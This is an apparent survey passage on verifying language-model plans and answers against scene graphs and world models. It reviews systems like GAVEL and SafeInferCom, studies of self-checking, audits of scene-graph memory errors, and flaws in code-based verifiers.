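Rana and colleagues built an early system of this kind, SayPlan, in 2023. It starts with a finished three-dimensional scene graph, simulates the language model's plan on it, and tells the model which actions are infeasible so that it can try again.

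In *VeriGraph* (Ekpo, Levy and colleagues, 2024), a vision-language model builds the graph from a photograph. Before a plate moves, code checks that the plate is in the graph and that nothing rests on it, then replaces the edge linking the plate to what it stands on. If a check fails, the model receives the error and the current graph. *VeriGraph* reported improvements over earlier methods of 58% on language instructions, 56% on tangram puzzles and 30% on matching a reference image. But Ekpo and colleagues scored each plan by applying its moves to a scene graph and inspecting the result, so these figures don't show whether a robot could have made the moves.

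In both systems the language model has to fix every error, even one with an obvious remedy. *GAVEL* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses code to make the obvious repairs. Its graph has nodes for rooms, objects and the robot, edges for relations such as "inside" and "holding", and labels for states such as open, switched on, cooked and washed. Nine actions can change the graph, including navigating, grasping, placing and opening.

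The language model first writes a complete plan, and code runs it on the graph until a precondition fails. If the action rules determine the remedy, as with the closed cupboard, the code inserts the missing steps and runs the plan again. It also checks that the final graph meets the goal, that the plan closes whatever it opened, and that hazardous appliances end up switched off. An edit can make a plan worse, so the code keeps the best version so far and stops if it returns to one it has already tried. The code sends other failures back to the language model, up to a fixed number of times, because it cannot easily work out, for example, that washing a plate means running the dishwasher.

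### What the repairs added

The first test had 100 household tasks, with reference plans averaging 12.2 actions. The table shows success rates and the average number of planning attempts for two small language models.

| Version | Qwen3-4B success | Attempts | Qwen3-8B success | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 21.8% | 1.0 | 41.2% | 1.0 |
| Errors returned to the model, as in SayPlan | 55.4% | 3.4 | 76.4% | 2.7 |
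| Repairs by code only | 67.7% | 1.0 | 76.2% | 1.0 |
| Full GAVEL | 88.8% | 1.7 | 91.8% | 1.5 |

Returning errors to Qwen3-4B fixed 43% of its failed plans, repairing them with code fixed 59%, and combining the two fixed 86%, assuming that no version broke a working plan. The full system was also faster than returning every error to the model, taking 15.0 seconds per task instead of 27.6.

A verifier with the right rules should not reject a working plan, so these gains probably came with few or no rejections of correct plans. The rules were easy to get right in this test because Wang and colleagues scored the plans with a fast program that follows the action rules of BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of household activities, and GAVEL's nine actions correspond one-to-one to the benchmark's. The scoring program keeps its own hidden account of where objects are, so the score is independent of the locations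 estimated in the record, but hardly independent of the record's rules about what actions do.

The second test had 500 instructions, each containing two to five tasks. Qwen3-8B completed 19.9% of them on its own, 75.6% when errors were returned to it and 92.6% with GAVEL. Another version, modelled on a system called EPoG, derived its actions from the difference between the current graph and the goal graph. It completed 60.2% and failed on exactly the 199 instructions that required cooking, washing or drying something.

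Of GAVEL's 38 remaining failures, 21 occurred before planning, when the system extracted the wrong objects from the instruction, and only 5 were plans that the robot could not execute. A verifier given the wrong objects or goals can approve a plan for the wrong task.

Success rates also rose for larger models. On 100 of these instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol went from 24.6% to 99.2% and Claude Sonnet 5 from 38.6% to 99.4%. Planning time hardly changed, so code must have made nearly all the repairs without calling the model again.

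The scores without GAVEL are surprisingly low for such models. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave language models 360 new competition-style planning tasks, some needing hundreds of steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, compared with 234 for the best conventional planner. The household instructions needed only about 19 actions on average. Perhaps the models understood the tasks but left out routine steps, such as moving next to an object before grasping it, or had little time to reason (planning took about 17 seconds). Wang and colleagues did not test returning errors to the larger models, so it is unclear how much of the gain required automatic repair.

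### Searching for objects

A robot may have a map of a house but no recorded location for the mug. For each object with an unknown location, GAVEL stores the probability that it is in each room. A small neural network estimates these probabilities from the object's name, using 11,218 examples of where objects were in other simulated homes. The object was in the network's top-ranked room only 47% of the time.

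As an invented example, suppose the mug has a 60% chance of being in the kitchen, 10 metres away, and a 40% chance of being in the dining room, 5 metres further. Ignoring the search within each room, the expected distance to the mug is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 15 = 12 metres. If the robot searches the kitchen during another task and finds no mug, the dining room's probability rises to 100%. GAVEL recalculates the most efficient order of the remaining tasks after each one.

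Using all the room probabilities and allowing reordering saved some walking but did not change the success rate. The average distance was 82.5 metres when the system committed to the most likely room and a fixed order, 79.7 metres when it used all the probabilities, and 78.0 metres when it could also reorder. With the true locations and reference plans, the average was 56.2 metres.

### Correcting the states a model imagines

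GAVEL's developers wrote its action rules by hand. In *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, Song and Cai (2026) train a small network to predict what each action will do. Their method, Hybrid World-Model Planning, represents a task as a graph whose nodes have a status such as pending, completed or failed. The language model chooses an action and writes down the state it expects to follow. The network, which has fewer than 100,000 parameters and learned from true transitions, makes its own prediction, and code compares the two:

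```
agreement  =  nodes that change in both predictions
              / nodes that change in either prediction
```

In a published example, the language model predicts that an action will complete nodes 3 and 7, but the network predicts a change only in node 3. The agreement is 1/2, and the system prompts the language model to revise its prediction or its action. The network also flags risky actions. One weakness of the formula is that it ignores what a node changes to, so two predictions agree fully even if one marks node 3 as completed and the other marks it as failed.

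The four benchmarks involve workflows, chains of software tools, shared resources and spreading faults. The last two columns of the table give the share of predicted node statuses that were wrong. The final row comes from a separate test in which the model follows links through a graph of facts.

| Test | Success, model alone | Success, hybrid | Wrong states, model alone | Wrong states, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
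| Four benchmarks, simulated model | 66.8% | 83.8% | 20.5% | 7.9% |
| Four benchmarks, real GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 17.6% | 3.5% |
| Graph of facts, real GPT-4o-mini | 83.3% | 87.2% | 88.8% | 79.7% |

The 17-point rise in success in the first row is weak evidence because it came from a program that imitated a language model. Song and Cai calibrated the program's error and correction rates on five runs of GPT-4o-mini in one benchmark and scaled them for the other three. With GPT-4o-mini itself, the hybrid method cut wrong states by 80% and used about 20% more tokens, but success could not rise because the model already completed every task without the method.

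The last row suggests that many wrong state predictions do not make a task fail. GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 83% of those tasks even though 89% of its predicted statuses were wrong. As in Bourigault's physics questions, a model can reach the right result from a false description.

The simulation also seems to understate the danger of a bad correction. Song and Cai tried networks with transition accuracy from 69.8% to 99.5%, yet the hybrid method's success rate stayed between 76.5% and 78.2%, and the least accurate network did better than the most accurate one. Their mathematical argument that correction reduces errors assumes that correction never makes a right prediction wrong, so it leaves out the harm a faulty verifier could do. Adding a separate verifier in the simulation cut invalid actions from 6.5% to 4.0% of the total, but the success rate fell slightly, from 83.8% to 82.5%.

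Learned transition models can be very accurate in orderly settings. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), cites a study in which trained language models predicted the next state correctly about 99% of the time in text-based household and science environments. At that rate, the chance of predicting 20 steps in a row correctly is about 82% if errors are independent.

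### Can a model check its own plan?

*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) argues against relying on a language model to check its own plans, although self-checking would avoid the work of writing action rules or training a network. It recommends using language models to propose plans and external verifiers to test them. The verifiers should be sound, meaning that they pass only plans that work under the stated rules. VAL, a standard example, simulates plans written in the planning language PDDL.

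*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023) reported an early experiment in which GPT-4 produced worse plans when it checked its own work than when an external verifier checked it. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) ran a larger comparison with 100 problems of each kind, including Game of 24, Blocksworld and a disguised version of Blocksworld. In Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. In Blocksworld, it must rearrange stacks of blocks, and the disguised version replaces the familiar words with misleading ones.

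| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | External verifier names first error | 15 fresh attempts, external verifier | Right answers GPT-4 rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% | 15.5% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% | 97.1% |

Self-checking hurt most where GPT-4 rejected nearly all correct answers, because the loop then replaced them with worse ones. It helped on Blocksworld, where GPT-4 rejected correct answers least often, but the external verifier helped much more.

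Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback hardly matters as long as the verifier is sound. Results on three of the tasks support this. On Blocksworld, however, success was 60% when the verifier reported only that the plan was wrong and 87% when it identified the first error. Blocksworld is the task most like tidying a kitchen, so specific error messages may help with household plans.

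Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, reached a more favourable conclusion with Gemini 1.5 Pro. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, self-checking raised the success rate from 49.8% to 85.5%, or to 89.3% with a majority vote over five checks. With feedback from VAL, the rate was 91.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68.0% to 89.5%, but the smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve on Blocksworld.

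Most of the improvement depended on the instructions for the check. The full prompt contained the action rules and instructions to take each action in turn, test its preconditions and write out the resulting state. On problems with up to seven blocks, this raised success from about 56% to 79.5%. Removing the rules lowered success to 74.4%, and also removing the three-step procedure lowered it to 64.0%. With instructions only to reason step by step about the plan, success was 57.5%, almost no improvement. The full prompt has the model build and update a record of the scene, much as GAVEL's code does.

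The checks in the two studies also made different errors. Bohnet and colleagues found that self-checking very rarely rejected correct plans, and that its main problem was accepting wrong ones. Accepting a wrong plan ends the search too early but does not damage a correct plan, so self-checking could raise accuracy even though it missed errors. A true validator still helped more than self-checking on harder problems. Accuracy with the validator was 92.7% on problems with up to seven blocks and 52.3% on a harder set of navigation puzzles, compared with 79.5% and 43.5% with a single self-check.

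### Evidence from newer models

In *SafeInferCom*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models trained to reason at length notice their own planning errors, using three models derived from DeepSeek-R1. Whenever the model wrote a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", the system paused it, had a copy of the model write out the plan so far, and checked that plan with VAL. On average, the models revised fewer than 37% of the plans that broke a rule.

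The models also abandoned valid plans. In a set of problems about operating a lift, 27 of the largest model's 32 failures came after it had reached a valid plan.

SafeInferCom releases a plan as soon as VAL accepts it and inserts an error message into the model's reasoning when a plan breaks a rule. The table shows success on 500 problems from five standard planning domains.

| Use of the validator | 7B model | 14B model | 32B model |
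|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4% | 54.8% | 82.8% |
| Checks finished plans, up to three rounds | 13.6% | 83.2% | 92.6% |
| Checks plans during reasoning | 14.2% | 78.2% | 93.2% |
| Both | 19.6% | 90.8% | 98.4% |

The smallest of the three models could rarely use the validator's error messages to produce a working plan, even though the validator was equally accurate for all three. Stopping at the first valid plan, without showing the model any error messages, raised the largest model's success rate to 88.6%.

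In VirtualHome, a simulated household whose scenes are graphs, the 14B model's success rate rose from 20% to 59% with checks during reasoning and to 69% with both kinds of check. Using both took more than six times as many tokens as a single unchecked attempt. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved every problem in the five standard domains. A language model may not be needed when the rules, starting state and goal are all available in the right format.

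Other recent results are mixed. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), GPT-5 translated plans into a formal model that a separate program then checked. The verdicts were right 96% of the time with GPT-5 and about 52% with GPT-4o, though some translations passed without fully matching the original plan. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) notes that even advanced reasoning models often struggle to judge their own work without a known correct answer. *Guided Verifier* (2026), a study of reasoning about images, found that a separately trained verifier did better than the answering model at every stage of that model's training.

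Self-checking is more likely to work when the check brings in new evidence. *VeriHarness* (2026) points out that a model can look up a specific doubtful claim during verification even if it had no reason to do so while answering. In *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026), the model lists ways an action could be wrong before taking it, then looks for evidence of each. With three recent models, this multiplied the number of completed tasks by 1.39 to 2.25 and the cost by 1.5 to 9.4. An earlier method, which approved actions by default, never looked at the application containing the fault in 53% of its failures, compared with 11% for the new method.

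None of these studies repeats Stechly and colleagues' comparison using a frontier model from late 2026, and the older GPT-4 results are a poor guide to how often such a model would reject a correct plan. Corrêa and colleagues still used VAL to check every plan, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks.

### What a simulated kitchen leaves out

Wang and colleagues ran all 100 single tasks in both their faster program and OmniGibson, BEHAVIOR-1K's full simulator, and every outcome matched. This supports using the faster program, but both tests used ready-made actions such as "grasp". The graph doesn't record whether an arm can reach the bowl or will hit the cupboard door. Once the robot has finished searching a room, the simulated camera has also found every object in it, whereas a real detector might miss the mug or mistake it for a bowl.

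Xu and colleagues used a real robot arm to stack blocks. A vision-language model turned a camera image into the starting state, SafeInferCom produced a plan that passed the validator, and the arm carried it out. They showed this on video but did not report a success rate. They state that their guarantee does not cover a wrong starting state, missing rules, or failures of perception and movement.

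A correct starting record can become wrong during execution. If the cupboard door sticks, the simulated effect of "open cupboard" is false, and every later step that passed the check depends on that effect. *As Expected?* (2026) therefore compares an action's expected result with what the system observes afterwards. Its verifier, Qwen3.6-Flash, agreed with human labels in 87% of easy cases, but in only 65% of cases that required interpreting a change in an object's state or position, such as whether a door had opened.

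## Audits of the world model

A correct record becomes wrong if a cupboard door sticks, but many records are wrong before the robot touches anything. Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026) print one such record, with its errors marked, in *Do Embodied VLMs Actually Use Their Scene-Graph Memory?* A simulated robot walked from a living room through a kitchen and a bedroom to a bathroom. A vision-language model listed the objects in each camera frame, and software merged the lists into a scene graph.

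The graph labels the living room a kitchen, lists a bed there that doesn't exist, and leaves out a sofa. It also puts the fridge in that room, because the robot saw the fridge through a doorway and the software assigns every object to the room the robot is in. The graph still gives the right answer to this route's question, which was whether the robot saw a sink or a houseplant first.

### Five kinds of error

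The table shows how errors in a record lead to wrong verdicts even when the verifier compares claims with the record correctly. The examples of ambiguity and staleness are invented.

| Error | Example | True claim rejected | False claim accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The graph leaves out the sofa | "There is a sofa" | "There is no sofa" |
| Invention | The graph lists a bed in the living room | "The living room has no bed" | "The living room has a bed" |
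| Wrong attribute | The graph labels the living room a kitchen | "The robot started in a living room" | "The robot started in a kitchen" |
| Ambiguity | The question concerns a red chair, but "the chair" also fits a blue one | "The chair is red" | "The chair is blue" |
| Staleness | Someone moved the mug from the sink to the table | "The mug is on the table" | "The mug is in the sink" |

Most answers say that objects are present, so objects missing from the world model mainly cause the verifier to reject true claims, while invented objects mainly cause it to accept false ones. A missing object leads the verifier to accept a false claim only if it treats a missing entry as proof of absence. A wrong attribute or an outdated entry can easily cause both errors, because it replaces a true fact with a false one. If a reference is ambiguous, the result depends on which object the verifier looks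 up. The driving record of Liu and colleagues falls short in both precision and recall, so it can cause both errors.

### How much of a house the graph keeps

Pandey, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Vision-Language Scene Graphs Serve as Memory*, measured such errors on 200 routes through simulated houses. Each route had four multiple-choice questions, such as which room had a bed or how many chairs were in the kitchen.

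MomaGraph-R1, a model with 7 billion parameters, produced the basic graphs. They included only 24.1% of the object types visible in each frame. The room label was right in about 45% of frames and changed 13.6 times per route, while the true label changed 2.1 times. Of the object types wrongly listed for a frame, 57% appeared nowhere on the route.

The researchers then made four repairs. They used sharper images, gave the model a fixed list of object names, renamed or dropped unreliable types, and divided the route into rooms at the doorways. The simulator supplied the door crossings, which a real robot would have to detect. With these repairs, recall rose to 49.2%, precision rose from 45.8% to 65.7%, and room labels were correct in 71.8% of frames.

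To test whether the graphs contained enough information to answer the questions, Pandey and colleagues wrote a program that answers by fixed rules and abstains when the graph doesn't determine an answer. The "wrong" and final columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Graph | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 27.2% | 23.2% | 49.6% | 54% |
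| Repaired | 37.4% | 18.0% | 44.6% | 67% |
| True objects, filed under the robot's room | 59.9% | 14.9% | 25.2% | 80% |
| True objects, filed under their own room | 80.4% | 7.6% | 12.0% | 91% |

Suppose a language model answered all 800 questions correctly, and a verifier written in code checked the answers by applying the same rules to the repaired graph. Based on these figures, the verifier would confirm 37.4% of the answers, contradict 18.0% and be unable to do either for 44.6%. It would reject 63% of the correct answers if it accepted only those it confirmed, and 18% if it also accepted those it could neither confirm nor contradict.

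The last two rows differ only in which room the software assigns to objects seen through doorways, and that difference lowers the score by 20.5 points. On questions about which room an object was in, the score falls from 86.2% to 31.2%, even though every object in the graph is real. Better object detection wouldn't fix this, because the graph also needs to record each object's location correctly.

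Counting fails because the graph doesn't track individual objects. For each object type, it stores the largest number seen in a single frame, so two chairs that never appear in the same frame count as one. With the repaired graph, the program correctly answered 10.8% of the questions about the number of objects in a room, while always answering "two" would have scored 63.1%. Using the true objects, each filed under its own room, raised the score to 76.9%. Some of the remaining errors come from the answer key, which covers only six frames per route, while the graph covers nearly every frame.

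Removing doubtful entries can also make a graph less useful. Dropping 25 unreliable object types and changing a few names raised precision from 47.5% to 65.7%, but the program's overall score fell slightly, from 36.2% to 35.2%. The score on questions about which object came first fell from 46.6% to 32.9%, because the graph no longer contained some of those objects. Strict filtering therefore makes a verifier accept fewer wrong answers but reject more correct ones. A milder version that dropped only nine types produced the best overall score of any extracted graph, 39.9%.

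*GraphPad* (2025) attributes omissions partly to timing, because the software picks which objects to keep before anyone asks a question. Its system lets the answering model search selected frames again and add what it finds to the graph.

### Better graphs, real video and lucky guesses

Pandey and colleagues also trained language models to answer from the graph, written out as text. Accuracy was 71.4% with the basic graphs, 75.9% with the repaired ones and 83.4% with the true ones. A model trained without memory of the route scored 64.8%, about twice the 33% expected from random guessing, so many answers were predictable from the questions alone. The researchers saw some test results while developing the repairs, which may have inflated the gain in accuracy.

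On real video, adding a graph lowered accuracy. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 2,362 questions about 274 scanned indoor scenes, using 16 frames from each.

| Input | Overall score | Counting |
|---|---|---|
| Frames only | 47.3 | 46.5 |
| Frames and the scene's graph | 44.0 | 35.3 |
| Frames and another scene's graph | 43.8 | 37.3 |
| The scene's graph only | 28.6 | 12.1 |

A graph from the wrong scene lowered the model's score about as much as the right one, which suggests that much of the loss came from having extra text in the prompt. But the graph's content may have mattered for some questions. On questions about the order in which objects appeared, the model scored 59.1 with frames alone, 53.8 with the right graph, and 46.2 with the wrong one.

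This test left out the rules for dropping and renaming objects and the division into rooms, so the fully repaired graphs might have done better. The result still differs from the InfoCoordiBridge experiments, where the fused record replaced raw detection text and greatly improved accuracy. Here the model had visual input from the scene, so a poor record could add less information.

### Whether the answer came from the graph

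A model may give a correct answer that agrees with the graph without having used the graph. Garg and colleagues test for this by giving the model the graph of a different route, leaving the question unchanged, and counting how many answers switch between right and wrong. If the model relies on the graph, many answers should switch.

The tests used the same 800 questions and showed the models a blank image, so facts about the route could come only from memory. One model received the graph as vectors, one for each object or room. Another received the vectors and a written version of the graph. Repeating the same test without a swap changed 9 to 12 answers through random variation.

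| Model's memory | What the researchers swapped | Right answers lost | Right answers gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors only | Vectors | 50 | 33 |
| Vectors and text | Vectors | 7 | 5 |
| Vectors and text | Text | 167 | 36 |

The model with both text and graph vectors as memory did not use the graph vectors. Its accuracy was 76.9%, compared with 64.8% for a model with no memory. The improvement came from the text, but anyone looking only at accuracy might have credited the graph vectors.

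Even the text helped mainly with questions about the route, such as the order of sightings, where it raised accuracy by 30 points. It raised accuracy by only 0.2 points on questions about what was where. Of the 167 right answers lost when the text changed, 134 concerned the route. The other 33 were roughly a tenth of the model's right answers about what was where, so the model would have given most of its right answers about what was where even with a record of a different route.

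Finding an answer in the record doesn't show that the model got it from there. Requiring the model to cite object identifiers, as InfoCoordiBridge does, doesn't show this either, because the model can choose an answer first and then find a matching entry. In that case, correcting the entry may not change the answer.

If a model reaches an answer at least partly independently of the record, agreement with the record provides some additional evidence that the answer is true. An answer copied from the record agrees with it even where the record is wrong.

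Bourigault's physics tests showed that models don't always ignore the state they receive. Garg and colleagues tested only one underlying model, trained on questions with predictable answers, and randomly reassigned the graphs only once. Their method is easy to repeat on any system whose designers claim that its answers depend on a record.

### World models written by language models

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to write a planning system's rules from descriptions of a situation, because writing them by hand takes time. Each world model had to define the players, the possible states, the available actions and the probability of each result.

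The researchers first ran a mechanical audit to check, for example, that the code ran, probabilities added up to one and every action led to a defined state. They also ran separate automated checks for required content and forbidden additions, and scored from 0 to 1 how closely the structure matched a reference.

| Setting | Passed mechanical audit | Passed semantic checks | Average structural match |
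|---|---|---|---|
| Nine simple games | 134 of 135 | 135 of 135 | 0.37 |
| Open-ended situations | 104 of 135 | 105 of 135 | 0.43 |
| Situations involving cultural norms | 125 of 140 | 133 of 140 | 0.55 |

The paper's summary table gives 136 for the last semantic result, but its detailed counts add up to 133. The structural scores use different kinds of reference, so the settings are not directly comparable. In the open-ended situations, nearly every world model that ran passed the semantic checks, but only 107 of the 135 in the main comparison got through an exhaustive test run.

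In the games, only 28 of the 134 mechanically valid models matched the reference exactly. The main error was added structure. For example, one game allows two levels of bid, and its instructions forbid inventing others, but Claude Opus 5 wrote a version with bids of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and 101 states in total. This version passed both the mechanical audit and the semantic checks, although its structural match was only 0.04.

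The extra bids change the strategies available to the players. A verifier using this world model would accept a plan to bid 3, although the real game doesn't allow it. Even a sound planner could choose such a plan, because it would be planning for a game with different rules. In the open-ended situations, four of the five language models mostly made the opposite error, leaving out expected structure.

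The average of 0.37 probably exaggerates how many of the models are wrong. The comparison penalises a model for splitting one state into several, even when the extra detail is harmless. Some examples written by hand to test the scoring method also lost points this way, and one scored 0.68. A looser comparison of the same game models gives an average of about 0.72. The invented bids are a clearer error because the instructions forbade them.

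Djaffal and colleagues also changed the country named in some descriptions. In one case, a robot handles an anonymous complaint about a manager. When the location was India, Llama 3.3 wrote a world model in which the robot could go from evidence to punishment in two steps. When the location was "USA (Native American)", the same complaint went through a chain of 16 states. This difference may be due to chance, because the researchers generated only one version for each location, and in the games, models often produced different structures from identical prompts. No human reviewers have yet judged whether the differences between locations were justified.

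### Mistakes in the answer key

Audits like these need a reference, and references also contain errors. CLEVR is a set of computer-generated images of simple shapes, each with a complete scene graph. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a program to generate 600 questions and answers from these graphs, 150 of each of four types. When the researchers checked them against the graphs, they found problems with 138.

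| Question type | Problem | Flagged, of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The answer contradicts the scene | 21 |
| Attribute | The description fits more than one object | 23 |
| Relation | The description fits more than one object | 70 |
| Relation | More than one answer is correct | 24 |
| Counting | None found | 0 |

The problems were in the questions, not the scene graphs. The program that wrote the questions checked for ambiguous wording but missed these cases. Nearly two-thirds of the relation questions were faulty, so a low score on them could have been due to the questions as much as the model. On the existence questions, a model that was right every time would have scored only 86%. Wang and colleagues removed all 138 faulty questions before testing for hallucination.

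Human annotations of photographs have similar problems. For *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), two people relabelled the 500 photographs behind POPE, a widely used hallucination benchmark that asks whether a given object is present. Of the benchmark's "yes" labels, 9.3% were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" labels. The original annotators had, for example, labelled a scooter as a motorcycle and missed people in the background. *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024) had earlier reported a plate labelled as a bowl, and a table that even people could not confidently call a dining table.

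A wrong "yes" label hides hallucinations, because a model that reports the non-existent motorcycle is marked correct. On the version of POPE that asks about randomly chosen absent objects, correcting the labels raised InternVL2.5-26B's false "yes" answers from 60 to 111, and most other models' counts also nearly doubled. Across all versions, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth of 17 models. Label errors this large also matter for refusal experiments with a target risk of 5%, because the measured risk could be well below the true risk.

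### Records that go out of date

A correct record can become dangerous when the scene it describes changes. *When Memory Lies* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) tested this on a grid of 64 squares, some of which contained deadly holes. The model had a written record of every square, but about 14% of the entries were out of date because the researchers had since added or removed holes. The model could also see the current grid as text. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a hole.

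| Model | No record | Outdated record | Record after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 74.4% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.0% | 49.6% | 31.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.6% | 21.6% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 8.0% | 12.0% | 10.0% |

To filter the record, each model compared the entries with the current grid and removed those that conflicted. This undid most of the harm from outdated entries for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though neither did better on this measure than with no record. The outdated record had affected Qwen3.6-Plus much less. Telling GPT-4o exactly which entries were outdated brought no detectable further gain, so its remaining errors probably came from choosing bad moves.

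Some models were much worse at finding outdated entries when the current grid was an image. Qwen3.6-Plus scored 0.887 and GLM-5.1 scored 0.067 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed entries and false alarms. GLM-5.1 flagged 4.5% of the entries that wrongly marked a deadly square as safe and 5.0% of those that correctly marked a square as safe. It gave fluent reasons for its verdicts but hardly used the image. In a small follow-up test with images, filtering did not consistently improve success in reaching the goal.

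Some robot systems treat old entries as provisional. *LookPlanGraph* (2025) marks every object in its initial graph as unseen until the robot's camera confirms its position. A verifier could use the same mark to withhold judgement on claims about objects the robot has not yet seen. Another system, DynaMem, updates its map as new images arrive. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), DynaMem succeeded in 70% of attempts to pick up and deliver objects in changing surroundings, compared with 30% for a system with a fixed map. Even DynaMem's map shows a moved object at its old location until the robot observes that the space is empty.

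## Audits of the verifier

A verifier can pass a false answer or reject a true one even when every entry in the record is correct and current. This can happen if it receives the wrong claim to check, compares text too literally, misjudges the evidence or cannot detect a relevant detail. Most published audits of verifiers use mathematics, financial data or medical text. Two of the studies below test verifiers on scenes, and several others use single images without a written record.

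### A sound check of the wrong claim

Yin built a system in which a language model splits a mathematics problem into subproblems and solves them, code checks the solutions, and the model combines them into a final answer. The code passed all 42 of its own test cases, but the complete system failed in three ways, shown here with invented equivalents from the street scene.

| What went wrong | Equivalent in the street scene |
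|---|---|
| The model split the problem into the wrong subproblems | The user asks about moving cars, but the verifier receives only the claim "three cars are ahead" |
| The model changed the answer after the check | The verifier passes "slow down", but the released answer says "keep your speed" |
| The model chose the condition to check | The model decides that an empty lane is enough reason to keep speed, and the verifier confirms that the lane is empty |

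Without the verification system, the model solved all 20 test problems in each of three runs. With it, the model solved 16, 15 and 13. Because the model already solved every problem without verification, the test could show harm but not improvement. Yin attributes the varying scores mainly to how the model split up the problems. Checking the final answer as well helped in one case, where the model had changed the correct range of 0 to 1 into −1 to 1.

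Another problem had two solutions, 0 and 2, but the model gave only 2. Substituting 2 into the problem confirmed that it worked but could not show that 0 was missing. Code that finds every solution and compares them with the model's answer detects the omission.

This remedy works only for what Yin calls formally specifiable properties. A program can decide these for every case in a range declared in advance, such as polynomial equations up to the fourth degree. The remedy doesn't cover open-world claims, such as medical diagnoses, because nobody has listed all the facts they depend on.

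The claim "these are all the pedestrians in the scene record" is formally specifiable, because code can compare the answer's list with the recorded pedestrians. A verifier could catch an answer that leaves out a recorded pedestrian this way, but only if it compares the whole lists instead of looking up the objects that the answer mentions. A claim to have listed every pedestrian in the street is an open-world claim, because the record may omit some.

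Yin also tried a formal rule for incomplete evidence on fictional patients. The Alvarado score estimates the risk of appendicitis from eight findings. If some are missing, the code calculates the lowest and highest scores still possible. One patient's range was 3 to 8, too wide to support the model's confident diagnosis. Another's was 7 to 9, which meant high risk whatever the missing value was.

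### Matching text too strictly or too loosely

Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, audited a verifier for explanations of credit-card recommendations. An optimisation program chooses the cards and records its reasons as numbered pieces of evidence. A language model then writes an explanation as a list of claims and declares which evidence, names and numbers each claim uses. Code applies four tests, called gates:

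1. The cited evidence exists.
2. Every declared name is on an allowed list.
3. Every declared number exactly matches an allowed string of characters.
4. The evidence is of the right type. For example, a claim that a card justifies its fee must cite a break-even calculation.

Only claims that pass all four gates reach the user. In the repair round, the model receives the error messages and rewrites its claims.

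| Model | Claims that pass, before repair | After one repair | Passing claims per explanation, before repair | After one repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.7% | 28.0% | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40.1% | 41.3% | 4.29 | 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 54.3% | 7.15 | 6.67 |

Gupta warns against reading the rejections as hallucinations. The third gate rejected some claims because the model had declared 2400.0 where the record had 2400.00. The code also wrongly passed a claim that mentioned "general purchases", a phrase missing from the allowed list, because the claim declared no names or numbers for the code to check.

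Three people judged whether each of 25 claims used only names and numbers from the evidence. The code had passed 10 of these claims and rejected 15 at the first three gates. All three people accepted four of the rejected claims and rejected one that the code had passed. Of the 24 claims with a majority verdict, the majority agreed with the code on only half.

Most rejections, however, came from the fourth gate. It was involved in at least 97% of each model's failing claims after repair, and in all 841 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. The original prompt did not say which type of evidence each kind of claim required. The error messages stated this rule, but most failures remained. In a separate sample of 25 such rejections, a majority of human raters agreed with the code on 22. These claims had unsuitable citations, but many may still have been true.

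Repair also made the explanations shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.6's explanations went from about 13.7 claims each to 12.3, losing passing claims as well as failing ones. The system keeps whichever version has fewer failing claims, so a model can do better by making fewer claims. A second repair round brought no clear gain. Gupta suggests two remedies but did not test them: comparing 2400.0 and 2400.00 as numbers, which would fix the formatting errors, and checking the prose separately, which could catch undeclared claims.

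A verifier can also pass wrong answers because its code checks too little. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a faulty checker accepted JSON records that had the required fields but the wrong values. It passed 86.9% of the incorrect records generated to test it, while a strict version passed none. The JSON test included no correct records, so it did not measure how many of those the strict version would reject. A scene verifier with the same fault would confirm that Veh_12 has a type without checking that the type is "van".

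Exact matching is often impossible for scenes, because someone has to decide where red becomes orange or how close two objects must be to count as touching. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026) describes a code-based verifier for objects, attributes and relations in computer-generated images. Its developers used 3,947 human decisions to set such boundaries, and it passes more than 15,000 automated checks. In an audit with new images, a version frozen beforehand agreed with 454 of 508 clear human labels (89.4%). After the developers used that audit to adjust the boundaries, agreement on the same labels rose to 94.7%, which probably overstates the agreement to expect on new images.

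### Citations that point to the wrong entry

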